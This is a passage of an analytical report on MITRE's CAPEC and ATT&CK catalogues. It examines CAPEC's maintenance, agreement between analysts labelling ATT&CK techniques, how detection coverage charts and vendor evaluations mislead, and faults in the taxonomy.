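One of the 17 fields was the execution flow, a step-by-step account of the attack. Only 227 entries, about 42% of the total, had one, although some patterns are too abstract to need one. Rich Piazza, who led much of the work on content, also pointed out that a pattern's steps may add little to those of its parent, and that copying the same text to each level would not help anyone.

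About 28 participants rated the fields in a live poll. They scored mitigations and related weaknesses highest and showed less interest in execution flows. The user experience group had also rated execution flows as less important than MITRE's team did. Two days later MITRE released version 3.7, with 56 new or revised execution flows. These may still be useful, since one participant thought inexperienced testers could need steps that experts skip. But a count of updated entries doesn't show whether users wanted the updates. The poll is weak evidence too, because it reached only people interested enough in CAPEC to attend and, as one of them pointed out, their votes depended on what the entries already contained.

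In *Community Discussion*, the closing session led by Summers, participants asked for training material, a programming interface and a single way to search CAPEC, CWE and ATT&CK together. One participant wanted better coverage of attacks that combine hardware and software to cause physical damage. Summers, who leads the work at MITRE, acknowledged that the supply chain entries needed more work.

People with different jobs also wanted different information. MITRE's *CWE CAPEC Board Meeting Minutes* (2021) record a suggestion to give each audience its own section within an entry. Version 3.9 partly met this need with filters that show different fields to, for example, teachers and penetration testers. The filters are better evidence of good upkeep than the four patterns added in the same release, because they addressed a problem users had reported.

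### Why MITRE hid the maturity status

Until 2022, each CWE and CAPEC page displayed a status such as "Draft" or "Incomplete". Seifried (2021), in *Question about the data*, asked fellow board members what it took for an entry to become "Stable". In CWE's data file, 79 entries were Stable, 514 were Draft and 607 were Incomplete. Under the file's rules, an Incomplete entry came with "no guarantee of quality". These figures are for CWE, but the same programme maintained CAPEC.

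Summers (2022) announced that MITRE would hide each entry's status from both websites but keep it in the downloadable files. Staff had not updated it consistently, and users gave it too much weight. Some system designers, for example, had seen "Draft" on a CAPEC entry and concluded the information was not final.

Hiding an unreliable status is defensible, but it did not improve any entry and removed a warning that some may have needed. Summers also assured users they could feel confident using all the content, which is hard to reconcile with the rule for Incomplete entries. Readers would have learned more about an entry's quality from a status that staff had kept up to date than they do from the date of the latest release.

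### Who uses CAPEC

MITRE's *Organization Usage*, last updated in June 2022, describes how fifteen organisations and projects use CAPEC. Several are threat-modelling tools that need a ready-made list of attacks. IriusRisk, for example, selects attack patterns based on a planned system's components. Rapid7's web scanner adds CAPEC references to its findings. IBM used CAPEC to group the attacks it had observed in 2016 and 2017, because a defender who knows only that denial-of-service attacks are common does not know which method to block.

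These descriptions show that CAPEC can be used in real work, but they give little evidence that it improves the work. AttackForge, which makes software for managing penetration tests, reports that its testers record vulnerabilities faster and write better reports, but gives no figures. The testing company Praetorian had to add its own list of product features to work out which patterns were most likely to matter for a client.

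Citations are even weaker evidence. MITRE's *Citations* list, last updated in February 2021, has 149 items, but some works appear twice and many seem to use CAPEC only for background knowledge. A few, however, are user studies, which can test whether the catalogue helps people.

CAPEC also shows signs of more recent use. The 2026 vulnerability record for Amazon's agent tools includes a CAPEC entry, and *CAPEC CWE Coverage*, part of the security company Mend's product documentation, links CAPEC patterns to CWE weaknesses. But software can add a CAPEC reference automatically once it has a CWE label, so a reference doesn't prove that anyone read the pattern or acted on it.

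ATT&CK may also be replacing CAPEC for some uses. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Using MITRE ATT&CK to Describe Vulnerabilities* explains how to use ATT&CK techniques to describe how an attacker exploits a flaw. For example, if a product sends passwords unencrypted, the attacker's steps are to sniff the network, obtain the passwords and log in to a valid account. CAPEC also covers sniffing, so an analyst could now describe this attack without using CAPEC.

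### Finished, unfunded or unused?

MITRE released CAPEC version 3.9 on 24 January 2023 and has not announced a newer one. In the last item on CAPEC's news page, from March 2023, MITRE thanks people for answering a survey. In June 2026, the home page still gave July 2023 as the date of its last update. There, MITRE directs anyone who wants to join ongoing discussions to the CWE website, but does not say that CAPEC has closed or name a successor.

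Parts of CAPEC may have stopped changing because they are finished. Cross-site request forgery works much as it did in 2023, so an old description can still be accurate. But MITRE did not treat the whole catalogue as finished, since it promised further changes to how entries appear in the notes for version 3.9. Some of CAPEC's links are also out of date, because they refer to version 12 of ATT&CK, and version 18 came out in October 2025 (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). CWE's entry for prompt injection is newer than CAPEC 3.9, so no CAPEC release can yet have linked a pattern to it.

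A direct test would be to collect attacks published in each year since 2023 and have two people independently assign CAPEC patterns to them. If the share of attacks that fit no pattern stays low, the catalogue is still adequate for those attacks. A rising share would show that it is falling behind. Attacks on AI agents would be a good place to look for such a rise.

Lack of money could also explain why CAPEC releases stopped, but the funding scare of April 2025 cannot, because it came more than two years after the last release. Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) describes that scare, which affected CVE and related programmes, including CWE. MITRE has kept publishing new versions of CWE, which suggests that it gave CAPEC lower priority rather than that the money for both ran out. Figures for budgets, staff hours and submitted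 patterns awaiting review would settle the question.

CAPEC is clearly used, but its use could be declining. One could count the share of new vulnerability records with a CAPEC entry each year and check how many of those entries a person chose. Interviews could then show whether anyone had changed a test or a safeguard because of a CAPEC entry. If nobody had, even widespread use would be weak evidence of usefulness.

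Additions to the catalogue need the same scrutiny. Nearly half of the 51 patterns that MITRE added in version 2.7 were for a new view on mobile devices. These mobile patterns made CAPEC more complete if they described attacks that no existing pattern covered. If they mostly split existing patterns into narrower ones, they gave analysts more entries to choose between, and more chances to disagree, without covering more attacks.

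## MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques: do analysts apply the same labels?

MITRE released two major versions of ATT&CK, its catalogue of intruders' techniques, in 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part of version 20 that covers company networks. An analyst labelling an attack must therefore choose among several hundred entries, and a second analyst may choose different ones.

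A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a network, and a technique is a method of achieving it. A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique, and a procedure is what a particular attacker did. *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (Das, Banik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of APT39, a group of Iranian state hackers who emailed their targets malicious attachments that installed a backdoor. The procedure is sending those emails, the sub-technique is "spearphishing attachment", the technique is phishing and the tactic is initial access.

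### Only what attackers have done

MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", and its entries cite public reports of attacks. Readers can use these reports to check that attackers have used a technique, which gives the entries some evidence of validity that a list based on expert opinion lacks. A defender who works from ATT&CK is also less likely to spend money on a purely theoretical threat. But real attacks can support two entries that largely overlap, so the reports don't ensure that similar entries differ in a way that matters.

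The rule also delays new entries. Version 19 added a technique for attackers who use public AI services to research their targets. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* lists two sources for it, a Microsoft report from February 2024 and a Google report from February 2026. The entry came more than two years after the Microsoft report, which MITRE had retrieved within a month of publication. Part of that delay may be due to MITRE deciding whether the behaviour deserved its own entry, rather than to a lack of evidence.

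A strict reading of the rule excludes attacks that only researchers have carried out, such as the malicious email that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It also excludes attacks that victims don't notice or don't disclose. ATT&CK is therefore more useful for showing what intruders have done than for predicting what could go wrong with a new kind of system.

MITRE is less strict about the sources within an entry. In a downgrade attack, an attacker forces a system to use an older, less secure feature. The references for this technique include a report on a response to ransomware and an article on a "red teaming technique", which is a method used by people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

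### Five measurements of agreement

Analysts usually apply ATT&CK labels to written reports, which rarely use MITRE's terms. For example, an analyst might read that malware "writes itself to the Run registry key to survive reboots". The matching technique is "boot or logon autostart execution", which shares almost no words with that sentence.

The example comes from *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which required reliable labels to test a program that finds techniques in reports. Four other teams measured agreement while building similar datasets. *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) also labelled sentences, using reports from the website The DFIR Report. In *CTI-HAL* (Della Penna, Natella and colleagues, 2025), raters chose which passages to label. *AnnoCTR* (Lange, Müller and colleagues,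 2024) compared the sets of techniques that two people found in whole reports. Das and colleagues asked raters to judge existing labels.

| Study | What the raters labelled | Raters and preparation | How they worked | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Each sentence of 150 reports | Three experts, with a qualifying test, a 20-page guide and five practice reports | Two raters per report, independently | Kappa 0.76 |
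| Ryan and colleagues | Each sentence of 83 reports, mostly case summaries | Two of the paper's authors, supervised by another | Mostly on separate reports, with cross-checks on 10% samples | Mean kappa 0.68 over 114 techniques |
| Das and colleagues | 147 existing labels from 25 reports | Two cybersecurity researchers with a written rubric | Independently | Weighted kappa 0.67 |
| Della Penna and colleagues | Passages the raters chose, in reports on one hacking group | Two annotators; the paper describes no formal training | Independently on these reports | Average alpha 0.70 |
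| Lange and colleagues | The set of techniques in each of nine reports | The main annotator, and a professional with five years' experience but no extended training | Separately | Average F1 54% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. For two raters, it is twice the number of labels they share, divided by the total number of labels they assigned. Unlike kappa, it does not subtract the agreement expected by chance.

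The five studies measured different things, so their results can't be ranked, and they don't show that agreement on ATT&CK labels is about 0.7, even though four of the five results lie between 0.67 and 0.76.

The figure of 0.76 is from the raters' first attempt, before anyone resolved their disagreements. Ryan and colleagues' two raters reached 0.68 only after they reviewed again 981 sentences with low agreement, nearly half of the dataset. Ryan and colleagues do not report the kappa from before this review.

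Their figure is also an unweighted average of the kappas for 114 techniques, 27 of which appear only once in the dataset. For each of those 27, kappa is 1 if both raters mark the same sentence and 0 if only one does. That result counts as much in the average as the kappa for "command and scripting interpreter", which appears 229 times. Kappa was below the team's target of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques.

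Both teams recorded only the parent technique, so two raters who would have chosen different sub-techniques of phishing still count as agreeing. Agreement would probably have been lower if the teams had recorded sub-techniques.

The 54% from 2024 is mainly of historical interest. ATT&CK had 193 techniques at the time, and Lange and colleagues write that their comparison is not a proper agreement study. They expected that more training would have raised the figure. Cheng and colleagues also got an F1 of 81% between their trained raters, but they averaged it over techniques instead of reports, so the gap does not measure the effect of training.

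Training and written guidelines probably raise agreement, because they settle questions that ATT&CK leaves open, such as whether to label a technique that a report only implies. In Cheng and colleagues' study, raters had to label at least 80% of 30 test sentences correctly, and any rater whose kappa fell below 0.60 in the practice round received more feedback. But none of the five studies compared trained and untrained raters on the same reports, so the size of the effect is unknown. The 20-page guide also contributed to the 0.76, so analysts who have only MITRE's definitions may agree less often.

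### Judging a label is easier than choosing one

The raters in Das and colleagues' study saw a report and a label that someone had already chosen, and decided whether the label was supported, partially supported or unsupported, given MITRE's definition. This is much easier than choosing a label from hundreds of techniques and sub-techniques, and a rater may accept a reasonable label that they would never have chosen themselves. The test also cannot detect techniques that the first labeller missed.

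| | B: supported | B: partially supported | B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 113 | 3 | 3 |
| A: partially supported | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| A: unsupported | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The raters gave the same verdict on 132 of the 147 labels, or 90%. Kappa is much lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which would be about 67% here because both raters accepted most labels. The weighted kappa used here also penalises a disagreement between "supported" and "unsupported" more than one between neighbouring verdicts.

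At least one of the two raters had reservations about 34 labels, and they gave the same verdict on only 19 of these. For six of the 34, one rater considered the label supported and the other considered it unsupported.

After discussing their disagreements, the raters dropped nine labels and changed 25, together 23.1% of the labels in the sample, even though the kappa was at a level researchers conventionally call "substantial". The team chose the 25 reports in the sample at random, so a similar share of the labels in the other 125 reports probably have problems.

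### What to label, and which label to use

When two analysts label a report from scratch, one may label a passage that the other ignores, or both may label the same passage with different techniques. An agreement figure can leave out the first kind of disagreement entirely.

Della Penna and colleagues give an example that separates the two. Two annotators read the same report on a suspected phishing campaign by APT29, a hacking group. One made 22 annotations and the other 19. Because people rarely highlight exactly the same words, the team used three text-comparison methods to decide which annotations referred to the same passage.

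| How the team matched passages | Passages both annotators marked | Same technique | Agreement on shared passages | Overlap across all 41 annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal text | 11 | 8 | 73% | 39% |
| Sequences of words | 12 | 9 | 75% | 44% |
| Similarity of meaning | 9 | 6 | 67% | 29% |

The last column uses the F1 calculation. With literal matching, for example, the annotators share eight labels, so the score is 2 × 8 / (22 + 19), or 39%. When they marked the same passage, they usually chose the same technique, but about half of their annotations had no counterpart.

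Della Penna and colleagues discarded these unmatched annotations before calculating alpha, which averaged 0.65 for this report and 0.70 across all the APT29 reports. Their alpha therefore measures how well two people agree on the label for a passage they both found, not how likely they are to find the same passages.

The overlap of 29% to 44% may understate how much the annotators agreed on what the attackers did. A report can mention the same behaviour in several places, and the annotators may have marked different mentions of it. Lange and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the sets of techniques for the whole report, but this method does not show whether two people relied on the same evidence.

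If analysts choose different labels for the same passage, MITRE may need to clarify or merge its entries. If they label different passages, they need a rule about how much evidence justifies a label, and rewriting the entries may not help.

Cheng and colleagues found both kinds among their trained raters. Some sentences described two actions, and the raters differed on which was the main one. Others implied a technique without naming it, for example by describing only its effect. A third group made the attacker's goal clear but not the method, for example by mentioning stolen data without explaining how it left the network. One rater would choose the most likely technique and the other would leave the sentence unlabelled.

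Missed passages matter most to a team that uses reports to decide which attacks it should be able to detect. If an analyst overlooks a technique, the team might not check whether it can detect that technique. A wrong label at least shows that the attacker did something at that point.

### What version 19 did to old labels

Even analysts who agree perfectly can produce misleading trends if the categories change. In version 19, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Stealth covers attackers who hide while security tools keep running. MITRE defines Defense Impairment as direct interference with those tools, such as switching off a firewall or deleting logs.

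D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reports that a speaker explained the change by saying that a tactic should be a goal, but attackers try to evade defences throughout an attack. The new distinction between hidden intruders and disabled security tools is also useful in practice, because they call for different responses.

The boundary between the new tactics is still unclear in places. MITRE lists "modify registry" under Defense Impairment, but describes it as an aid to "defense evasion, persistence, and execution", although it had just retired defense evasion as a tactic. Some techniques appear under both new tactics, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). Das and colleagues used version 19.1 but did not measure agreement on tactics separately, so their study cannot show whether the split made labelling more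 consistent.

MITRE also reorganised the techniques. It calls an old entry "revoked" if another entry replaces it, and "deprecated" if nothing does. The changelog shows that one new entry, T1685, "disable or modify tools", replaced three old ones: the broad technique "impair defenses", an entry with the same name as T1685, and an entry on blocking the signals that security tools collect. Two entries on clearing system logs became sub-techniques of T1685.

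Suppose a company suffers the same attacks every year: intruders disable a security tool in 20, block its signals in 10 and clear Windows logs in 15. Under version 18, the company would count 20 cases of "disable or modify tools". Under version 19, it would count 30 under the entry with that name, or 45 with its sub-techniques. A manager who compared a year labelled under version 18 with one labelled under version 19 would see a sharp rise, even though the attacks were the same.

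D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that the Stealth tactic kept Defense Evasion's identifier, TA0005. A dashboard that counts TA0005 will still work, but it will count a narrower set of behaviours, so the total may fall. To compare records over time, each record needs to include the ATT&CK version as well as the name or identifier.

The changelog can serve as a crosswalk, a table that maps categories from one scheme to another. It can convert the three old entries that MITRE merged into T1685, but it can't split T1685 back into them. Overly broad old labels are also hard to convert. Ryan and colleagues used version 17.1, and about 59 of their labels (2.9%) are "impair defenses". The official replacement is T1685, but the old definition also covered firewalls, which now belong under T1686. Because the team did not record sub-techniques, someone would have to reread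 those sentences to update the labels correctly. Until then, a program that gives the right label under version 19 could count as wrong when tested on this dataset.

Companies face similar work with the rules they use to detect attacks. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* tells users of its security software to update the labels on their own rules so that their coverage stays accurate. A rule with an outdated label can still detect the same attack, but a chart based on the new categories may show that attack as not covered.

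## Coverage charts: what a filled cell shows

Companies keep the labels on their detection rules up to date partly because they use the labels to draw coverage charts. An ATT&CK coverage chart is a grid with a column for each tactic and a cell for each technique. A green cell means the company has a rule for detecting that technique. The chart therefore shows what the company claims to detect (its control coverage), but buyers and managers sometimes read it as a measure of how safe the company is.

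### How a cell turns green

A detection rule searches records from computers or networks and raises an alert when it finds a match. One rule in Carbon Black, a product that monitors laptops and servers for attacks, looks for uses of the Windows event log program to clear logs. It ignores a few cases in which administrators do this legitimately. The rule carries the ATT&CK label "indicator removal", so charting software colours the cell with that name.

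A cell can turn green with only one rule. Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, explain that "90% coverage" means at least one rule for 90% of the techniques. Some charts, such as TeskaLabs's (2026), use darker green for techniques with more rules, but ten rules that look for the same program may detect little more than one would.

One rule can also fill several cells. A rule from Splunk, a widely used monitoring product, checks for certain Windows processes that start the command-line tool PowerShell, and it is labeled with six techniques. Some techniques belong to more than one tactic. In an example from the security company NetSPI, a single command that changes a Windows setting falls under two techniques and three tactics.

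A rule works only if the right records reach it. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, describes an analyst who searched web traffic logs for file hashes (digital fingerprints of files), which those logs don't contain. Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports data from CardinalOps, a company that sells tools for closing such gaps. On average, 13% of the rules in companies' central monitoring systems could never raise an alert, because of problems such as misconfigured data sources. A chart that only counts labels still shows green cells for those rules.

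A rule may also catch only one version of a technique. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) contrasts rules that rely on details of a particular attack tool with rules that look for the underlying behaviour. A tool-specific rule may pass a test with that tool but miss an attacker who uses another.

Other rules flag too much harmless activity. One Splunk rule matches any use of curl or wget, two programs that developers run all the time to download files. Splunk gives the rule a confidence of 10 out of 100, but the rule fills the cell for "ingress tool transfer" as fully as a reliable one would.

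Finally, someone has to act on the alert. NetSPI's *How to Paint a Comprehensive Threat Detection Landscape* recommends recording where a detection doesn't lead to an alert or a response. A chart of labelled rules cannot show these failures.

### Three products and 191 techniques

To find out how vendors use ATT&CK, Virkud and colleagues collected the rules of three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) as of October 2022. ATT&CK then had 191 techniques. The team ignored sub-techniques because vendors did not commonly use them as labels.

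Vendors give their rules scores to help analysts decide which alerts to examine first. Confidence is the likelihood that an alert indicates an attack, severity is the damage the attack could do, and risk combines the two. The team recalculated coverage using only rules with higher scores:

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with a technique label | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 105 (55%) | 100 (52%) | 92 (48%) |
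| Coverage by rules of medium risk or above | no score | 43% | 42% |
| Coverage by rules of high risk | no score | 25% | 26% |
| Coverage by rules of high severity | 46% | no score | 26% |
| Coverage by rules of high confidence | no score | 46% | no score |

For Splunk and Elastic, removing the low- and medium-risk rules halves coverage. Carbon Black has no risk scores, and its coverage falls much less when only high-severity rules count. The cut-offs are approximate because the team borrowed them from a scale for rating software vulnerabilities.

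Virkud and colleagues conclude that low-risk rules inflate coverage. That is fair for the rule on curl and wget, but Splunk's confidence scores suggest that many of the other rules are sound. About 88 techniques have a high-confidence Splunk rule, and only about 48 have a high-risk one. So at least 40 of the roughly 52 techniques that lose coverage when only high-risk rules count still have a high-confidence rule. Those rules may help an analyst piece together an attack by detecting behaviour that does little damage by itself.

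No product had a rule for 53 of the techniques, so a company that bought all three would still reach only 72%. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and inferred why vendors had left them out. They found three main reasons:

- **Detection would work poorly.** In "execution guardrails", malware checks that it is on the intended victim's computer before it acts. Many ordinary programs also gather information about the computer they run on, so a rule would raise many false alarms.
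- **The activity happens elsewhere.** An attacker who studies a company's social media pages leaves no trace on its laptops.
- **Detection depends on the customer.** To spot the theft of an application's access token, a vendor needs to know which applications the customer runs.

The most common specific reason for a gap was an ineffective detection method, which applied to 21 of the 53. MITRE describes the suggested detection as ineffective for 14 of those, and the researchers judged it ineffective for the other seven. They didn't ask the vendors for their reasons, and they could not explain two of the gaps.

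It was also possible to fill some of the 53 empty cells. Sigma, a public collection of rules that volunteers help to write, covered 151 techniques, or 79%. The three products together covered 138, so Sigma must have had rules for at least 13 techniques that none of them covered, though those rules may have been noisier than a vendor would accept.

### One command, two different cells

The team also found 37 threats, including malware, hacking groups and vulnerabilities, named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one. The three products together linked 14 techniques to the hacking group FIN7, and no two products linked the same one.

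These figures are far lower than the agreement between analysts who label the same report, but they compare rules that may cover different activities of the same hacking group. If one vendor writes a rule about the group's emails and another writes one about its malware, both can label their rules correctly and still have no label in common.

Rules that detect the same action are better evidence. Elastic and Splunk each have a rule that detects nslookup, a program for querying internet addresses, when it runs with certain options, and the two rules differ by only one option. Elastic labels its rule "application layer protocol", under the tactic in which attackers send commands to a machine they have taken over. Splunk labels its rule "exfiltration over alternative protocol", under the tactic for stealing data. An analyst could therefore draw different conclusions about what the attacker wanted,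 depending on the product. A company that switched products would also see the green move to a different cell, although it could detect almost the same commands.

In another case, a single command triggers a rule in all three products. Carbon Black and Elastic label it as manipulation of an access token, while Splunk labels it as use of a command interpreter and modification of a system process. Virkud and colleagues consider all these labels reasonable. They give several such examples but don't count how often near-identical rules carry different labels.

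The study describes the products and ATT&CK as they were in 2022, and both have changed since. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) found in *Credible Threat Detection?*, a later study of Sigma, that contributors keep revising rules, often to reduce false alarms that users report. They also found some community changes to vendors' rules that could make an attack easier to hide. A rule can therefore get better or worse while its label and the colour of its cell stay the same.

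### Counting the ways to perform a technique

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a more detailed measure, implementation coverage, in September 2026. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) divides each technique into "implementations", which are ways of carrying it out that differ in what happens on the computer. The measure is the share of these implementations that a set of rules can detect.

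Attackers often create a scheduled task, which makes Windows run their program at a set time. They can create one with PowerShell, with the Windows program schtasks.exe, with a task definition in an XML file, or by directly editing the Windows Registry, a database of settings. If the full list has eight implementations, and a company has one rule for schtasks.exe and another for PowerShell, its implementation coverage is 2/8. The cell is green, but an attacker who edits the Registry would avoid both rules. A second rule for schtasks.exe would make the cell darker on a shaded chart, but the score would remain 2/8. A rule that detects the Registry edit would raise it to 3/8.

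The score treats all eight implementations as equally important. If nearly all attackers use schtasks.exe, a company that detects it may catch most attacks with a score of 2/8, while a company that doesn't could miss them with a score of 5/8. The total also depends on how finely the technique is divided. MITRE used a language model to extract implementations from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a collection of small tests that imitate attacks. If the model had split one of the two detected implementations into two, the same rules would score 3/9. Having two people divide the technique independently could show how stable the total is.

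Feffer also proposes two measures of detection quality. One is robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal a rule relies on. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) grades robustness from 1 to 5. Level 1 is for short-lived values, such as a file name that the attacker can change in seconds. The middle levels are for signals tied to a particular tool, and level 5 is for signals central to the technique. In the scheduled-task example, a rule that looks for a known malicious task name would be at the bottom, and a rule that detects a change Windows must make for any new task would be near the top.

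Precision is how well a signal separates attacks from normal activity. Precise signals are often easy for an attacker to avoid. For example, an alert about the malicious task name is almost certainly right, but an attacker can easily change the name. The change that every new scheduled task requires is hard to avoid, but it also occurs whenever an administrator schedules a backup.

The Center's calculator is quick to use because it computes all three scores from the text of the rules. It takes robustness and precision from a standard list of values for each type of record, so its precision score is an estimate, not the share of a company's alerts that were right. That share can differ between companies, since a signal that is rare at a law firm may be routine at a software company. A broken log feed or a team that ignores its alerts would not lower the score, because neither changes the text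 of the rules.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense tried the scoring approach on 144 Sigma rules that use Windows Security logs. Its *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* concludes that ATT&CK labels alone do not show the depth or quality of coverage. This supports the criticism of simple charts, but it does not establish whether the new scores predict which attacks a company will catch. One could test that by calculating the scores for several companies and then running the same simulated attacks against each.

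MITRE has suggested a similar test for its related guidance on ambiguous techniques, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate activity. Cunningham (2026) asks defenders to apply the guidance to one or two techniques, track changes in false alarms, workload and missed attacks, and report back. Those results would be evidence of the guidance's usefulness, especially if some teams continued without it for comparison.

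### From chart to target

Managers use coverage charts to plan their own work, but customers also use them to choose products. Virkud and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. They also found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in advertisements. Staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that customers often chose products by advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

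This rewards vendors for filling cells, and an easy way to fill one is to write a loose rule that raises constant false alarms. Vendors apparently hadn't done much of this in their 2022 rule sets, since they left about half the cells empty and gave many of their own rules low scores. The pressure seems to have affected marketing more than engineering. Marketing staff at one vendor welcomed the study because they hoped it would reduce the emphasis on coverage in product comparison reports.

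Vendors also advertise their results in MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations. These results are stronger evidence than a chart of labels, because MITRE imitates the methods of known attackers and records how each product responds. But MITRE chooses the attacks, so a perfect result means a product detected every step of those attacks, not that it can detect every technique in ATT&CK. MITRE (2025) stresses that it does not rank vendors.

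In the 2025 round, MITRE imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda. Sophos advertises "100% detection" of the 16 attack steps and 90 sub-steps. A footnote limits the claim to the "Configuration Change" run, which vendors enter after adjusting their products' settings. A customer who keeps the original settings may get a different result.

Cynet advertises 100% coverage in the initial run, with no changes to its settings, and "zero detection false positives". *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by the research firm Forrester, reports that Cynet, Sophos and Cybereason all blocked something in a separate MITRE test in which every action was harmless. Cynet's claim can still be true, because it concerns the detection tests and the harmless actions were part of the protection tests. But a buyer who saw only the advertisement would not learn that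 Cynet had blocked harmless activity.

The number of alerts also varied widely. Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful for each scenario. The products with few alerts did not necessarily detect less, because they grouped related alerts into cases. Sophos and Trend Micro may hide some of their less urgent alerts from the user, so their totals may look worse than they were. A detection percentage does not show how many alerts a product produces or whether it groups or hides them.

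Forrester's analysts have criticised such percentages for years. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* points out that a product that raises an alert for every technique may overwhelm its users with alerts. For example, listing files and folders is an ATT&CK technique, but employees do it all day. Some security teams would rather the product logged this activity without an alert, so a lower score could be better for them. In SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*, the Forrester analyst Allie Mellen warns that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only its best results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition.

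MITRE responded in 2025 by changing its test to give more weight to accurate, informative alerts and to whether products stopped an attack. It also had to drop a protection test in which an attacker tampers with the systems that verify users' identities, because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from legitimate administration. If MITRE could not tell the two apart in an attack it had planned, a rule with the right label may not be able to either.

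The number of vendors taking part fell from 19 in 2024 to 11 in 2025. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew, citing the resources required. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, September 2026) reported that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined a programme run by the British testing company SE Labs.

### The "bingo card" and its defenders

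Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card* more broadly criticises teams that tick off techniques as they learn to detect them. Legitimate users also use most of these techniques, so a single one rarely proves an attack. Attackers usually give themselves away through a sequence of techniques. A team could therefore have a rule for every step and still miss the attack, because each alert looks harmless by itself. The article also warns that detecting one variant of a technique doesn't mean a team can detect the whole technique. For example, attackers have several methods of process injection, in which they run their code inside another program.

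Forrester does not reject the checkboxes altogether, and charts have good uses. A security team with no rules for detecting password theft can see the gap at once on a chart, but would struggle to spot it in a list of 900 rules. *Measuring and Improving Cyber Defense Using the MITRE ATT&CK Framework* (Hubbard, 2020) covers ways to use ATT&CK to find missing data sources and test rules. The government of Western Australia also uses ATT&CK to plan monitoring. The WA SOC's *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)* includes advice on which records to collect, such as reviewing high-volume network traffic first so that agencies don't store large amounts of low-value data. These recommendations come from experienced practitioners, but measuring how much the charts help would require comparing teams with and without them.

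For planning, an empty cell is often more informative than a green one, because it leads a team to consider whether it needs a new rule, another kind of product or no action. A green cell is riskier because it gives the team no reason to look further. The different labels for nslookup are a reason to check an empty cell before spending money, since the team may already have a suitable rule under a neighbouring technique.

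### Faults in the taxonomy and misuse of it

One way to tell a fault in ATT&CK from a misuse is to ask whether the problem would remain if everyone followed MITRE's advice. MITRE tells users not to treat the techniques as a checklist or assume that detecting one variant is enough. Equating 90% coverage with 90% security is therefore a misuse, because buyers who followed this advice wouldn't do it.

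Overlapping techniques are a fault in a taxonomy because even careful analysts would disagree about which one applies. For example, CVE-2021-4034, a vulnerability in a Linux program, lets a user gain administrator rights. Carbon Black labels it "abuse elevation control mechanism", while Elastic and Splunk use "exploitation for privilege escalation". Virkud and colleagues find the two definitions hard to tell apart and consider both labels valid. A member of MITRE's staff told them that varied labels might be good. That is plausible when an experienced analyst uses a label to explain an alert, but not when someone counts labels to compare products.

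The breadth of techniques is harder to classify. "Scheduled task" is a valid category for describing what attackers do, because the purpose is the same whichever tool they use, but it is too broad to show what a rule can detect. The fault therefore lies in the choice to count it in a coverage chart. Broken log feeds and unread alerts are problems with a company's defences that no change to ATT&CK would fix.

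MITRE still has some influence over the misuse, because several features of ATT&CK encourage it. The list has a fixed number of entries, so anyone can calculate a percentage covered. The cells are the same size, although some techniques are far more common or harmful than others. Vendors choose their own labels, and no rule specifies how much a product must detect before a technique counts as covered. MITRE has also used the word "coverage" loosely. *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules in four collections that "contain coverage" for each technique, and a hurried reader could easily take that count as a measure of protection.

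The percentage also depends on which techniques are in the total. Carbon Black's rules covered 105 of 191 techniques, or 55%. Excluding the 53 that no product covered, on the grounds that most are unsuitable for this type of product, would raise the figure to 76%. If all 105 were still separate entries in the October 2026 version, which has 227 techniques, the figure would be 46%. The product would detect the same attacks in each case. MITRE could make such figures less misleading by marking which techniques each type of product can realistically detect, so that vendors and buyers use the same total.

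## Experiments with threat catalogues: do they help people find threats?

Coverage charts guide spending on existing systems, but many teams use a threat catalogue earlier, for threat modelling. This means looking for ways an attacker could misuse a system, ideally while its design is still easy to change. Microsoft, for example, recommends its list of agent failures for this purpose. Researchers can test whether a catalogue helps by giving it to some people but not others and comparing their work.

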